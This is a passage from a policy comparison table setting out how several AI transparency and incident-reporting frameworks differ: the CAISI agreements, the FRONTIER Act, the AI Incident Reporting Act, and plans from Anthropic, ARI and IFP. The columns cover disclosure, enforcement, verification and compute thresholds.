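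| CAISI agreements | No; mainly private | — | By agreement | No enforcement role | CAISI's own tests | At least five developers | Companies appear free to leave |
| White House accord | — | — | — | No legal force | External audits | Companies that signed | — |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | — | Format of summaries | — | Verifiers for the largest developers | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus revenue and spending tests | — |
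| AI Incident Reporting Act | — | — | Yes | Yes, except for safety risks | Commerce Department subpoenas | Models that the Commerce Department designates | — |
| Anthropic's draft | — | — | — | — | Registered evaluators | Frontier developers | — |
| ARI's plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, within categories set by law | No penalty for truthful disclosure alone | Government examiners, later also private verifiers | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million yearly training spending | Nine years |
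| IFP's plan | Mostly public | — | Companies choose most metrics | — | CAISI staff inside companies | Frontier companies | — |
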